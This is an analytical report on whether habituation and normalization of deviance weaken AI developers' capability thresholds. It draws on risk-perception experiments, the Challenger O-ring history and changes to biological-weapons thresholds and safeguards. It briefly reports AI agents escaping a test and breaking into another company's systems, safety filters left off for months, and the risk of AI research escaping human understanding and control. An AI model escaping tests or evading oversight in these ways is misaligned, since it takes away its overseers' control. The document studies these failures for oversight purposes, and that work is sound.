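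A threshold's wording determines how open it is to the kind of dispute that surrounds AGI. Thresholds defined by a sum of money, a number of volunteers or a working piece of malicious software leave little to reinterpret. Phrases such as "expert-level" or "able to do the work of a researcher" invite dispute because people can always find something that the expert has and the model lacks. The missing creative spark that Goertzel describes may be a fair reason to withhold the title of AGI, but it would be a bad reason to conclude that a model could not automate dangerous research.

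The consequences of a capability can also change. If banks add a second check, the same model becomes less dangerous. In that case the developer can point to the new check, but there is no comparable change in the world to point to when people have merely stopped being impressed.

Deep Blue's victory was also visible to everyone at once, but a dangerous ability may cause no harm for years. During that time, the people who might worry about it see the model mostly as a tool that answers email and fixes code.

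## What experiments and the Challenger disaster show about growing used to danger

For almost fifty years, psychologists have studied how people judge the dangers they live with. Their results partly support the common belief that people get used to things, but people can get used to a danger in several ways. They may stop remarking on it or stop counting borderline cases as dangerous. They may also still believe it is dangerous but no longer want much done about it.

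### Familiar risks and dreaded risks

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, with two colleagues, published a study of how people judge 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. Members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands rated each one on nine characteristics, such as how new its risks were, how well science understood them and how much people dreaded them. Two dimensions accounted for most of the variation in the ratings. The first, dread risk, is high for hazards that could kill many people at once and that frighten people at a gut level. The second, unknown risk, is high for hazards that are new, poorly understood and slow to show their effects.

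Familiarity lowers unknown risk, but judgements of overall risk closely followed dread and deadliness, so a hazard could become familiar without seeming much safer. In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the study with 75 American online workers in August 2013, showing how views of the same 30 hazards had changed after 35 years.

| | 1978 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the risks (1 = new, 7 = old) | 4.41 | 5.33 |
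| How little exposed people know of the risks (1 = known precisely, 7 = not known) | 3.78 | 2.99 |
| Dread (1 = common, 7 = dread) | 2.85 | 2.84 |
| Judgements that the present risk is acceptable | 40% | 66% |
| Judgements that the activity should be safer | 50% | 26% |

People ranked the risks in nearly the same order in both studies, with a correlation of 0.83. In the later study, they saw the hazards as older and better understood and were much more willing to accept them, though they dreaded them as much as before.

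This may have little to do with habituation. Fox-Glassman and Weber think the most likely explanation is that many of the hazards really had become safer. For example, the share of Americans who smoke fell from 34 to 19 per cent, and the rate of gun deaths fell by about a third from its peak in 1975. The 1978 participants also came from an environmentally minded group that may have had stricter standards.

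The 2013 participants rated handguns the riskiest of all 30 items, but on average judged their present level of risk to be about right. In 1978 people had wanted the largest reductions in the risks they rated highest, but by 2013 that relationship had disappeared. The average for handguns could hide a political dispute, because people who would tolerate more risk offset people who want less. Even so, people can evidently accept a risk without thinking it is small. A company that accepts a risk in this way might keep its description of a dangerous capability but weaken its promised response.

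### When danger becomes common

Another group of experiments tests where people draw the line around a category. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 Harvard students a series of 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each one was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range stayed at 50 per cent. For the others, it began to fall after the first 200 dots and dropped in steps to 6 per cent. Those students began to call dots blue that they had earlier said were not blue.

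Warning students that blue dots would become rarer did not prevent this. In a version with 91 students, the researchers told some of them to judge the same dot the same way throughout, and offered some of that group a $10 bonus if they were among the five most consistent. The instruction alone did not help. When the bonus was added, the estimated shift was about 30 per cent smaller than with neither, but it did not disappear.

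The effect also appeared in judgements of danger and ethics. As threatening faces became rare, students began to see neutral faces as threatening. Participants acting as an ethics board reviewed 240 research proposals, and they grew stricter about ambiguous proposals once clearly unethical ones had become rare.

All of these results concern things that become less common. They suggest that people would tighten their standards as danger recedes, but dangerous abilities in AI models are becoming more common. Levari and colleagues tested an increase once, with 22 students. As the share of blue dots rose from 6 to 50 per cent, the students became less likely to call a borderline dot blue. If evaluators of AI models respond in the same way, they might stop counting a partial break-in as a warning sign after watching many models break into computer networks. But the experiment was small, and the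 researchers did not repeat it with faces or research proposals.

A second test has produced mixed results. In a 2022 study, Devine and three colleagues showed 419 young women a series of computer-generated bodies and asked whether each was overweight. As thin bodies became more common, the women became more likely to call an ambiguous body overweight. Clearer Thinking, which repeats published psychology experiments, repeated the study in 2024 with 201 women and found no significant effect. It blames the design, which showed very few bodies in the range where judgements were most likely to shift, and does not regard its result as strong evidence against the idea. The study is only an indirect test of rising prevalence, because the women were judging whether bodies were overweight, and those bodies became rarer, as blue dots did in most of Levari's experiments.

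Older research points the other way. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) note that when people search images for a target, they miss more targets when targets are rare, because they become more reluctant to call an ambiguous item a target. According to *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of how people recognise cancerous cells, common targets usually make observers readier to say yes. If AI evaluators followed this pattern, those who often see dangerous behaviour would flag more borderline cases. The direction of the effect can depend on whether observers learn after each answer if they were right. Evaluators of AI models rarely learn this, because nobody finds out whether a model they cleared would have helped someone to cause a catastrophe. The laboratory evidence therefore makes it plausible, but does not establish, that people's idea of danger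 shrinks as dangerous abilities spread.

### How quickly unusual weather becomes normal

Laboratory tasks of this kind involve a few hundred quick judgements, but weather lets researchers study the same process over years. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States, written between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week, they compared the temperature with the average for the same week in 1981–1990 and counted how many posts mentioned the weather.

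People posted more about the weather when it was unusual for the place and season. But once a county had been unusually cold at the same time of year for more than five years in a row, the cold no longer produced extra posts. Interest in unusually hot and humid weeks seemed to fade even faster, though the estimates are less precise. The researchers inferred that people judge the weather against what they experienced two to eight years earlier, and that the weather two to four years earlier matters most.

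People might have stopped posting about the weather because the temperature no longer bothered them. To check this, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures made those posts more negative, even after five to ten years of exposure. This is the best evidence that people can stop remarking on a harmful change while it still harms them.

The researchers then applied the estimated moving baseline to high-emissions climate projections. Temperatures in the United States rise greatly over the century when measured against a fixed 1981–2010 baseline, but against the moving baseline the average year feels only slightly warm, and about a quarter of years feel cooler than expected.

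The study covers only average temperatures, and Moore and colleagues expect storms, fires and floods to be harder to get used to. Posting about the weather is also a rough measure of concern, and its relationship to support for climate policy is uncertain. A visible disaster caused by an AI model would be more like a flood than a warm week. But most dangerous capabilities improve for some time before anyone uses them to do serious harm, and during that time the comparison with slowly rising temperatures is reasonable.

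### A model of a baseline that lags behind

A short calculation, with illustrative numbers that do not come from any study, shows why a moving baseline can be a serious problem. Suppose a capability starts at zero and grows by g units a year. People compare it with a baseline, the level they have come to regard as normal. The baseline moves towards the current capability, closing the gap at a rate of 1/L per year. Under steady growth, it ends up L years behind.

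The felt excess is the gap between the capability and the baseline. Progress adds g to it each year, while adjustment removes the fraction 1/L. After t years the felt excess is

gL(1 − e^(−t/L)).

As t grows, the term in brackets approaches 1, so the felt excess approaches gL and never exceeds it. At that level, people get used to progress as fast as it happens.

Suppose capability grows by 1 unit a year and a company's staff will raise the alarm when the felt excess reaches 3.

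| Year | Capability | Felt excess if L = 2 | Felt excess if L = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.0 | 4.3 |

If the baseline lags by two years, the felt excess never exceeds 2, so the alarm never sounds, however capable the model becomes. If it lags by five years, the alarm sounds after 5 × ln 2.5, or about 4.6 years, when the capability is also about 4.6. A fixed trigger at capability 3 fires at year 3 in both cases. People with short memories are therefore worse at noticing steady change, even if everyone agrees on how alarming a given change would be.

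Faster progress partly offsets the problem. If capability grows by 2 units a year and the baseline lags by two years, the felt excess can rise to nearly 4. The alarm then sounds after about 2.8 years, when capability is about 5.5, whereas the fixed trigger fires after a year and a half. A sudden advance can also set off the alarm. After ten years of steady growth with a two-year lag, the felt excess is almost 2, so a jump of a little more than 1 unit is enough. AI capabilities often jump when a company releases a new model, which makes habituation less likely than it would be under smooth growth.

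The model also assumes that 3 is the right place for the trigger. If serious danger begins only at capability 6, the five-year baseline gives adequate warning and the fixed trigger fires much too early. Nobody has measured how long the lag is for AI. The weather results suggest a few years, but people may adjust to a chatbot they use every day much faster than to a warm week that comes once a year.

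### Showing gradual change as a yes-or-no fact

How people see a gradual change also depends on how it is presented. Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) tested this with graphs in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*. They told participants about a fictional town where people traditionally skated on the lake in winter. Some participants then saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and others saw a graph of whether the lake had frozen each year. The researchers generated both sets of data with equally strong trends.

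*Graphs that make the frog jump*, a summary from SciCommBites, reports that people who saw the lake graph rated the effect of climate change on the town at 7.5 out of 10, compared with 6.6 for people who saw temperatures. With real data from five lakes, the ratings were 7.8 and 6.7. Across experiments with 799 people, the difference was 0.40 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect. *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the researchers' own account, reports that people who saw only the lake graph also thought the temperature had changed more.

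A further experiment suggested why. Of the people who saw the yes-or-no data, 73 per cent thought the pattern had changed at a particular point, compared with 56 per cent of those who saw temperatures. Liu and colleagues call this an "illusion" of sudden shifts, because the underlying change was gradual in both cases.

A capability threshold also turns a gradual change into a yes-or-no fact, so these results give some reason to expect that crossing one would attract more attention than a rising test score. But the experiments measured what people thought after looking at a graph once, and the researchers have not yet tested whether anyone acts differently. People could also get used to a yes-or-no fact. After a lake has failed to freeze for twenty winters, another winter without ice attracts little attention, and the tenth model to cross a threshold may not attract much either. The "illusion"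 is a further reason for caution, because a model just below the threshold may be almost as dangerous as one just above it.

### How NASA came to accept damaged O-rings

Organisations can get used to danger too, and the best-known example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Each of the shuttle's two booster rockets was built in segments, and rubber O-rings kept hot gas from leaking through the joints. The design did not allow for any erosion of the rings, but after the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eaten into one.

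In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan describes a sequence that engineers repeated. They found a sign of danger, formally acknowledged that it raised the risk, studied it, concluded that the risk was acceptable and recommended that the shuttle fly. They had technical reasons for accepting the risk. In laboratory tests, an O-ring with deeper damage than any flight had caused still sealed its joint. The joint also had a second ring as a backup.

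Each time engineers accepted damage, they changed what counted as normal for the next flight. They began to compare new damage with the damage they had already accepted, although the original design had allowed none. In January 1985, after the coldest launch yet, they found that hot gas had blown past the main ring in a joint. On a flight that April, gas burned through a main ring and damaged its backup. NASA responded with a formal constraint on launches, but waived it for each flight that followed.

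On the night of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, argued against launching Challenger the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and they feared the O-rings would not seal. Managers at Thiokol and NASA overruled them. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the burden of proof had reversed by the time of the Challenger launch. NASA had once required engineers to show that a launch was safe, but those who wanted to stop this one had to show that it was unsafe. They could not, because no shuttle had ever flown in such cold weather. The standard of evidence for a capability threshold can weaken in the same way.

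Vaughan argues that the managers were competent, followed the rules and sincerely thought the launch was safe. She rejects the view that they knowingly gambled with the astronauts' lives. If she is right, nobody can detect normalization of deviance by asking people whether they have lowered their standards, because they will honestly answer that they have not.

A run of successes is less reassuring than it feels. Challenger was the 25th shuttle mission. If every flight had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the chance that the first 24 would all return safely was (24/25)^24, or about 38 per cent. NASA could therefore well have had a perfect record while running a risk it would never have accepted openly. Drivers who don't wear seat belts make a similar mistake. Almost every trip ends safely, so they seem to learn from experience that buckling up is wasted effort.

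Familiarity alone does not explain the decision to launch Challenger. The launch had already slipped several times, and managers were under pressure to fly. Some of the engineers who knew the damaged rings best objected most strongly the night before the launch. They had accepted the erosion on earlier flights, but the colder forecast gave them a reason to think that this launch was different. This suggests that a new condition can undo some of the effect of a long run of successes.

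### Applying the Challenger case to AI companies

Barkett and colleagues argue that companies building AI are vulnerable to the same kind of drift. Besides Challenger, they examine the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019. They draw four mechanisms from these cases and earlier research.

One mechanism is production pressure, which makes safety work look like an obstacle and forces people who want to slow down to justify themselves. Another is false assurance from prior success, as in the Challenger disaster. A third is structural secrecy, in which information about danger exists inside an organisation but does not reach those who could act on it. At Three Mile Island, operators had long dealt with minor faults informally, without reporting or analysing them. The last mechanism is the erosion of independent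 oversight. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis for the 737 MAX on behalf of the aviation regulator, and the regulator's managers overruled some of their own engineers who raised concerns.

Barkett and colleagues offer evidence of each mechanism in AI. They cite the race among leading companies and between the United States and China as production pressure. They see false assurance in the habit of treating a release without incident as proof that the model and its tests were sound. They cite public complaints by departed safety researchers that their companies put products first as a sign of structural secrecy. On oversight, they observe that AI companies write their own safety policies, run most of the tests and decide whether they have complied, much as Boeing helped certify its own aircraft.

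The evidence on oversight is the strongest, because anyone can check it in the published frameworks. The evidence of false assurance is much weaker. Barkett and colleagues mention a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident shows that testing can itself be dangerous, but not that earlier successes had made OpenAI careless. The following month, OpenAI announced that it was pausing some of its training, partly because of a security incident, whereas NASA kept flying the shuttle after each discovery of a damaged ring. The claim that the burden of proof has already reversed does not fit every company, since Anthropic's 2024 policy required the company to make the case that a model was far enough from its thresholds.

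Another difficulty is that all three cases ended in disaster. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that such cases show how drift works but not how often it leads to failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. If the mechanisms are that widespread, they must also be present in many organisations that never have a catastrophe, so finding them at an AI company is fairly weak evidence of how much danger the company is in.

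Barkett and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The full record of how standards drifted becomes available only after a disaster. Engineers can measure the erosion of an O-ring, but it is often unclear whether an AI model's odd behaviour is a warning sign. People in AI safety are also more aware of these dangers than NASA or Boeing were, although awareness may not help if the organisation stays the same. Most importantly, they caution that "consistency is not proof", because the departures of researchers and the revisions of safety policies fit normalization but also fit companies that are learning under difficult conditions.

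They propose that researchers tell the two apart by classifying every revision of each company's policies as stricter or looser and checking whether the changes follow safety findings or rivals' moves.

This study would be useful, but it could not isolate the effect of familiarity, because a company that loosens its policy after a rival's release may be responding only to competition.

### Public concern about AI

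American polls suggest that familiarity does not always reduce concern, since worry about AI has not declined as more people have used it. The Pew Research Center found that in 2021, 37 per cent of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The figure was 52 per cent in 2023 and 50 per cent in 2025. Between the summer of 2023 and early 2025, the share who had ever used ChatGPT rose from 18 to 34 per cent.

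Concern therefore rose sharply when chatbots first became popular, then stayed roughly level while use nearly doubled. This counts against a simple version of the familiarity hypothesis, in which exposure alone makes people relax, and is consistent with the finding that dread of 30 older hazards did not change in 35 years. But the polls have two important weaknesses. They do not follow the same individuals, so regular users could have become calmer while others grew more worried. The question also covers every kind of concern, including jobs, privacy and false information, and someone who worries about losing work to AI may have no opinion about whether it could help a novice make a weapon.

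### The missing evidence about people who set thresholds

None of these studies included the people who write capability thresholds or decide whether a model has reached one. Those people might apply a standard more consistently than the students in Levari's dot experiments, who had to judge each dot quickly and from memory. They have written definitions, colleagues who can challenge them and weeks to decide. But they might also be less consistent, because they work with the models every day and their employers lose money when they decide that a model has crossed a threshold, whereas the $10 bonus in the dot experiments rewarded people for keeping their standard steady.

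The length of the lag is also unknown. Researchers could estimate it by asking the same evaluators at regular intervals how alarming they find a described ability, before and after models acquire it. They would need a comparison group with less exposure to the models, since everyone's opinion might change for some other reason, such as new evidence about how attacks happen.

A company could run a more direct test with records it already has. It would save transcripts of borderline cases, such as a model that completes half of a simulated bank theft, and every few months mix them unlabelled with new ones for evaluators to grade for danger. If evaluators graded the same transcript as less dangerous each time, and no new evidence about theft had appeared in between, their standard would have loosened while the written threshold stayed the same.

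## Thresholds for help with biological weapons

Biological weapons were the first real test of AI companies' capability thresholds. Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each concluded that a new model was close enough to being able to help people make such weapons that it needed extra precautions. A year later, such assessments were a routine part of releasing a leading model, and Anthropic had rewritten its weapons thresholds twice.

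### How the wording changed

Anthropic's lower threshold concerns help for amateurs who want a known kind of weapon. Its higher threshold concerns help for capable teams, and now applies to new kinds of weapon. The table shows both thresholds in successive policies, including Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Version 2.2 kept the thresholds of version 2.1, and version 3.4 kept those of version 3.3.

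| Version | Lower threshold | Higher threshold | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Access to the model substantially raises the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks | Only early ideas, such as AI becoming the main source of danger in a field like biological weapons | Starting point |
| 2.0, October 2024 | The model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to get and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | None | Lower: clearer |
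| 2.1, March 2025 | Unchanged | The model can substantially improve the weapons development of moderately resourced state programmes | Higher: stricter, because it is new |
| 3.0, February 2026 | As before, but only for chemical and biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | The model can significantly help threat actors, such as expert-backed teams, to get and use weapons far more damaging than COVID-19 | Lower: looser. Higher: looser on weapons and harm, stricter on who counts |
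| 3.3, May 2026 | Unchanged | The model can replace scarce experts, so that a well-resourced team could develop a new weapon as damaging as COVID-19 or worse | Higher: clearer, looser on the help required, stricter on harm |

Version 2.0 was mostly an improvement. It is hard to test whether a model raises the risk of catastrophe in general, but a company can recruit science graduates and measure how much the model helps them. The policy also specified that Anthropic would compare what someone with funding, a year to spend and no special expertise could achieve with the model and with the online resources of 2023. However, Anthropic has a list of the specific abilities that would count, which it treats as sensitive, so outsiders cannot fully check its decisions.

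Version 3.0 loosened the lower threshold as part of a redesign of the whole policy. Help with a small chemical attack might no longer count, and help with a nuclear weapon certainly would not. Anthropic gave no separate reason for either change in the changelog. Crossing the higher threshold also came to require less of Anthropic. In 2025 it expected that crossing this threshold would require ASL-4, a stronger level of safeguards that it had not yet defined. Since version 3.0 it has promised only to cover more uses with protections at least as strong as its existing ones, and to advise policymakers on the most worrying threats. It now only recommends much stronger security.

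OpenAI loosened its wording for experts too. Under its 2023 framework, a model reached the High level if it enabled an expert to develop a new threat, or a novice with basic training to create a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat. The 2025 version kept the criterion for novices, for biological and chemical threats. Help for experts now counts only at the Critical level, and only if the new threat is highly dangerous. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework had one threshold for amateurs and another for experts developing new biological threats. In February 2025 it replaced both with a single threshold for helping actors with few resources to cause mass casualties.

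At all three companies, the threshold for amateurs has therefore lasted better than the one for experts, perhaps because help for experts is harder to define. An expert can already do much of the work, and almost any good research tool makes it easier.

### The first activation

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, its third level of safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had prepared these safeguards because it expected one of its next models to need them. *Activating ASL-3 protections* says the company had not yet determined whether Opus 4 did. But its policy required it to treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2, the ordinary level.

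The most direct evidence came from a small uplift trial described in the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). Groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while others also had Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. According to *Claude 4*, a technical summary of the release, the control group scored 25 per cent and the group with Opus 4 scored 63 per cent, each plus or minus 13 points. Opus 4 multiplied the score by 2.53 and Sonnet 4 by 1.70. Anthropic had set the limit of acceptable risk at a factor of 2.8.

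Opus 4 was below the limit, and Anthropic could have used the result to rule the capability out, but it decided the score was too close. This was sensible, because the trial was too small to distinguish 2.53 from 2.8. At the extremes of the stated margins, the ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3. The measure also has a ceiling, since a group that scores 25 per cent without the model cannot score more than four times as high with it. *Claude 4 You*, a blog post on the release, raises this problem and relays a reply conceding that the metric is "a bit weird in the way it caps out".

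The other evidence was mixed. The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code* reports that experts who probed Opus 4 found "substantially increased risk" in parts of the process of acquiring a weapon. But both new models made critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding, and on some automated biology tests Opus 4 did about as well as an older model. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company was not certain the model posed a severe risk but had not ruled one out.

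Anthropic had changed its policy twice shortly before the launch. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below, arguing that thresholds do not naturally come in discrete levels. Then, eight days before the launch, version 2.2 stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders. A footnote defines them as people who have standing access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. Because the definition depends on access, not skill, the standard no longer covered the employees best placed to steal a model. This was a clear loosening, and some observers had lost patience. A forum post from the day of the launch was titled *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*.

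Neither change affected whether Opus 4 would trigger ASL-3. Anthropic applied its threshold more strictly here than the trial's limit required. But the ability was still new, so the decision is weak evidence of how people behave once they are used to it.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind follow

OpenAI rated a model High in biology for the first time on July 17, 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer. The company had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and it called the rating precautionary. On August 1, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the early-warning level for its weapons threshold. This alert is set below the threshold itself, so the company was not reporting that the model had crossed the threshold.

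Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards because they could not show that their models were safe. They kept the burden of proof on those who wanted to go ahead, which NASA did not do before the Challenger launch. The two companies relied on different evidence. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed Anthropic's trial but no trial by OpenAI, Google DeepMind or four other developers.

### Which safeguards lasted

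The May 2025 safeguards included classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic also vetted the users it exempted from the classifiers, paid outsiders to find jailbreaks, and hired firms to watch black markets for other jailbreaks. The 2026 policy turned many promises into recommendations but kept these safeguards. In *Version 3.0*, Anthropic committed to maintaining or improving them, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* includes this among the things Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do.

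By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was also more willing to say that a model had crossed the lower threshold. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's findings, reports that Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview had probably done so, because the model could save even experts substantial time. If familiarity had dulled Anthropic's judgement, the company should have become slower to reach this conclusion as its models improved.

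The filters became much broader in 2026. Anthropic has described the 2025 measures as narrowly focused on certain weapons-related tasks, and at first they covered only biological weapons. When the company released Claude Fable 5, the filters blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex tasks and give a malicious user significant uplift.

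On August 7 Anthropic retrained the filter, which reduced the number of biology questions passed to the weaker model by about 85 per cent. Fable 5 could now explain a blood test, but it still could not help with virology, toxicology or molecular design. The safeguard is looser than at launch but broader than in 2025. Better knowledge is a reasonable explanation for the change, because Anthropic had planned to refine the filter, consulted experts and retested it. But commercial pressure also favours a looser filter, because false alarms annoy customers. Anthropic reported the 85 per cent fall, but said only that the new filter would "generally" still catch dangerous requests.

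Protection against model theft has not kept up with the danger the models pose. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of that document, notes that ASL-3 still does not require protection against sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers. Anthropic concedes that neither it nor any other leading developer can stop such attackers. The standard has not changed since version 2.2, but it now applies to models that are far more useful to a weapons programme than Opus 4 was.

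### What later uplift studies found

Anthropic's 2025 trial measured how well people could write a plan. Active Site, a biosecurity research group, tested laboratory work that summer and published its results in February 2026. It randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models. About 5 per cent of those with the models completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People with the models did somewhat better on most individual tasks. The researchers' combined estimate was an improvement of about 1.4 times, but the margin of error included no improvement.

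Evidence like this could justify relaxing the lower threshold, since it suggests that a good written plan does not turn a novice into a competent laboratory worker. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and companies had released better ones by the time the study came out. So few people in either group finished that the trial could also have missed a modest benefit.

Some researchers think practical skill is a weaker barrier than such results imply. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge, or know-how learned only by doing, as a barrier. They discuss a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out the complex chemistry needed to make an explosive. They warn that poor assessments create a false sense of security.

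Evidence from real users also does not justify less caution. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) lists biological misuse among the activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to WDBO (2026), an American radio station, unnamed actors tried to use Anthropic's models for research that could have led to biological weapons.

Anthropic did not use the laboratory result to loosen the lower threshold. Two months after Active Site published the result, Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had probably crossed that threshold.

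### Eleven months without filters

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a serious failure that Anthropic disclosed in a risk report on August 14, 2026. From May 2025 until April 2026, the biological filters did not run on the platforms Anthropic uses to collect human feedback on its models. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the record of anything they flagged. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, often too poorly to stop even an amateur with bad intentions.

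Anthropic then had a model search every message people had sent during those months. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from the company's own teams and 378 from safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the safety tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real risk, partly because most conversations were short. It also thinks the discovery is evidence that similar failures are more likely.

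The gap undercuts the argument for version 2.2, which was that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. In the month of that revision, Anthropic mistakenly began giving unguarded models to a group that grew to tens of thousands of people.

Familiarity cannot explain how the gap began, because the gap dates from the introduction of the safeguards, before anyone could have grown used to them. Familiarity could help explain why nobody noticed the gap for eleven months, but the missing records are a simpler explanation. The case is closer to the structural secrecy that Barkett and colleagues describe. Anthropic's response was the opposite of normalization, because it published the failure and raised its February rating of the risk from weapons of known kinds from "very low" to "low".

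For new kinds of weapon, the report also rates the risk as low, with substantial uncertainty. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, sets out the estimates behind this. Anthropic gives each threat actor a 1 to 10 per cent chance of attempting to make such a weapon, and each attempt a 1 to 10 per cent chance of success. It then puts the chance that someone uses the weapon at 5 to 20 per cent per decade. Multiplied together, these give a risk per actor of between

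0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 1 in 200,000

and

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1 in 500.

With ten such actors, the total would be between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the lowest and highest figures Mowshowitz mentions. He thinks several of the estimates are too low, especially the chance of accidental release. The highest total is 400 times the lowest, so calling the risk "low" involves a lot of judgement.

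### From helping experts to replacing them

The most disputed change is Anthropic's May 26, 2026 revision of its higher threshold. Since February, the threshold had covered a model that could "significantly help" threat actors. It now covers one that can "functionally substitute" for the scarce expertise that is the main barrier to developing new weapons. *Version 3.4* explains in footnotes that such a model would let a team do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. The team might have millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading programmes. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

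The change made a difference within three months. In its August report, Anthropic said that its models may give significant uplift to the relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold. Under the February wording, an outsider could reasonably have concluded that the models had crossed the threshold. That conclusion is not certain, because the February wording also required a weapon far more damaging than COVID-19, whereas the new wording requires only comparable damage.

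Anthropic explains in the changelog that the revision is meant "to better track the threat model of concern". It called the change a clarification when it released Claude Opus 4.8, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a page on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company documents. That description has some merit. The detailed definition in version 2.2 described a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists coming close to the abilities of a world-class, state-backed team. The May 2026 wording describes much the same thing, so in this respect Anthropic returned to its earlier meaning after three months with a vaguer version.

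But under version 2.2, a model also crossed the threshold if it substantially accelerated existing work or dramatically reduced technical barriers. Neither is now enough by itself. A model that let a weapons team work ten times as fast but could not replace its leading specialist would probably have crossed the 2025 threshold, and it might not cross the present one.

Mowshowitz makes a similar objection. He accepts that replacing scarce experts is a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one. He also complains that Anthropic "moved some goalposts" when it assessed Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5 but fewer filters, though he says it took the danger very seriously.

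More generally, Mowshowitz expects a leading company to change its threshold, or find a way around it, if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. If the danger is obvious, he expects the same company to act as if a model had crossed the threshold, whatever the threshold's exact wording. He would allow a company to loosen its rules on good evidence, but he wants a much higher bar when a model is about to trigger them. He also thinks companies should sometimes accept the burden of following a rule they have come to consider foolish.

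The timing supports his concern. Anthropic rewrote the threshold the month after crediting Mythos Preview with saving experts substantial time, and it cited no new study when it explained the change. Active Site's trial had come out by then, but it studied novices. Most likely, Anthropic realised that its wording covered more than it had intended when a model came close to meeting the threshold. The change could be an honest correction, but people are also most likely to find reasons for the answer they want in this situation.

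Commercial pressure is harder to assess. Meeting the old threshold would have required Anthropic to do little more than it already was, since the filters on Fable 5 went well beyond the ones it had promised. But it might still have hurt the company commercially. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, and few companies would want to tell investors that their product can significantly help people develop new biological weapons.

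The evidence is mostly against familiarity having eroded the biological weapons thresholds, although its effect should be easiest to detect where a threshold is easy to keep. People who had stopped worrying about biological weapons would be unlikely to release Fable 5 with almost every biology question blocked. Familiarity should have affected the lower threshold most, since that threshold is older and describes an ability that Anthropic's staff have dealt with since Opus 4. Anthropic did narrow it in February 2026, but two months later still judged that Mythos Preview had probably crossed it.

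## Thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research

The reason for having a threshold for AI research is less obvious than for biological weapons, because a model that can do AI research harms nobody directly. The main worry is that such models could speed up the development of better ones. A company could then reach its other thresholds before its safeguards are ready, and its staff could lose track of the work that models do for them. According to Zinner, Anthropic warned in its prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public, that parts of its research could become hard for any group of people to understand and control.

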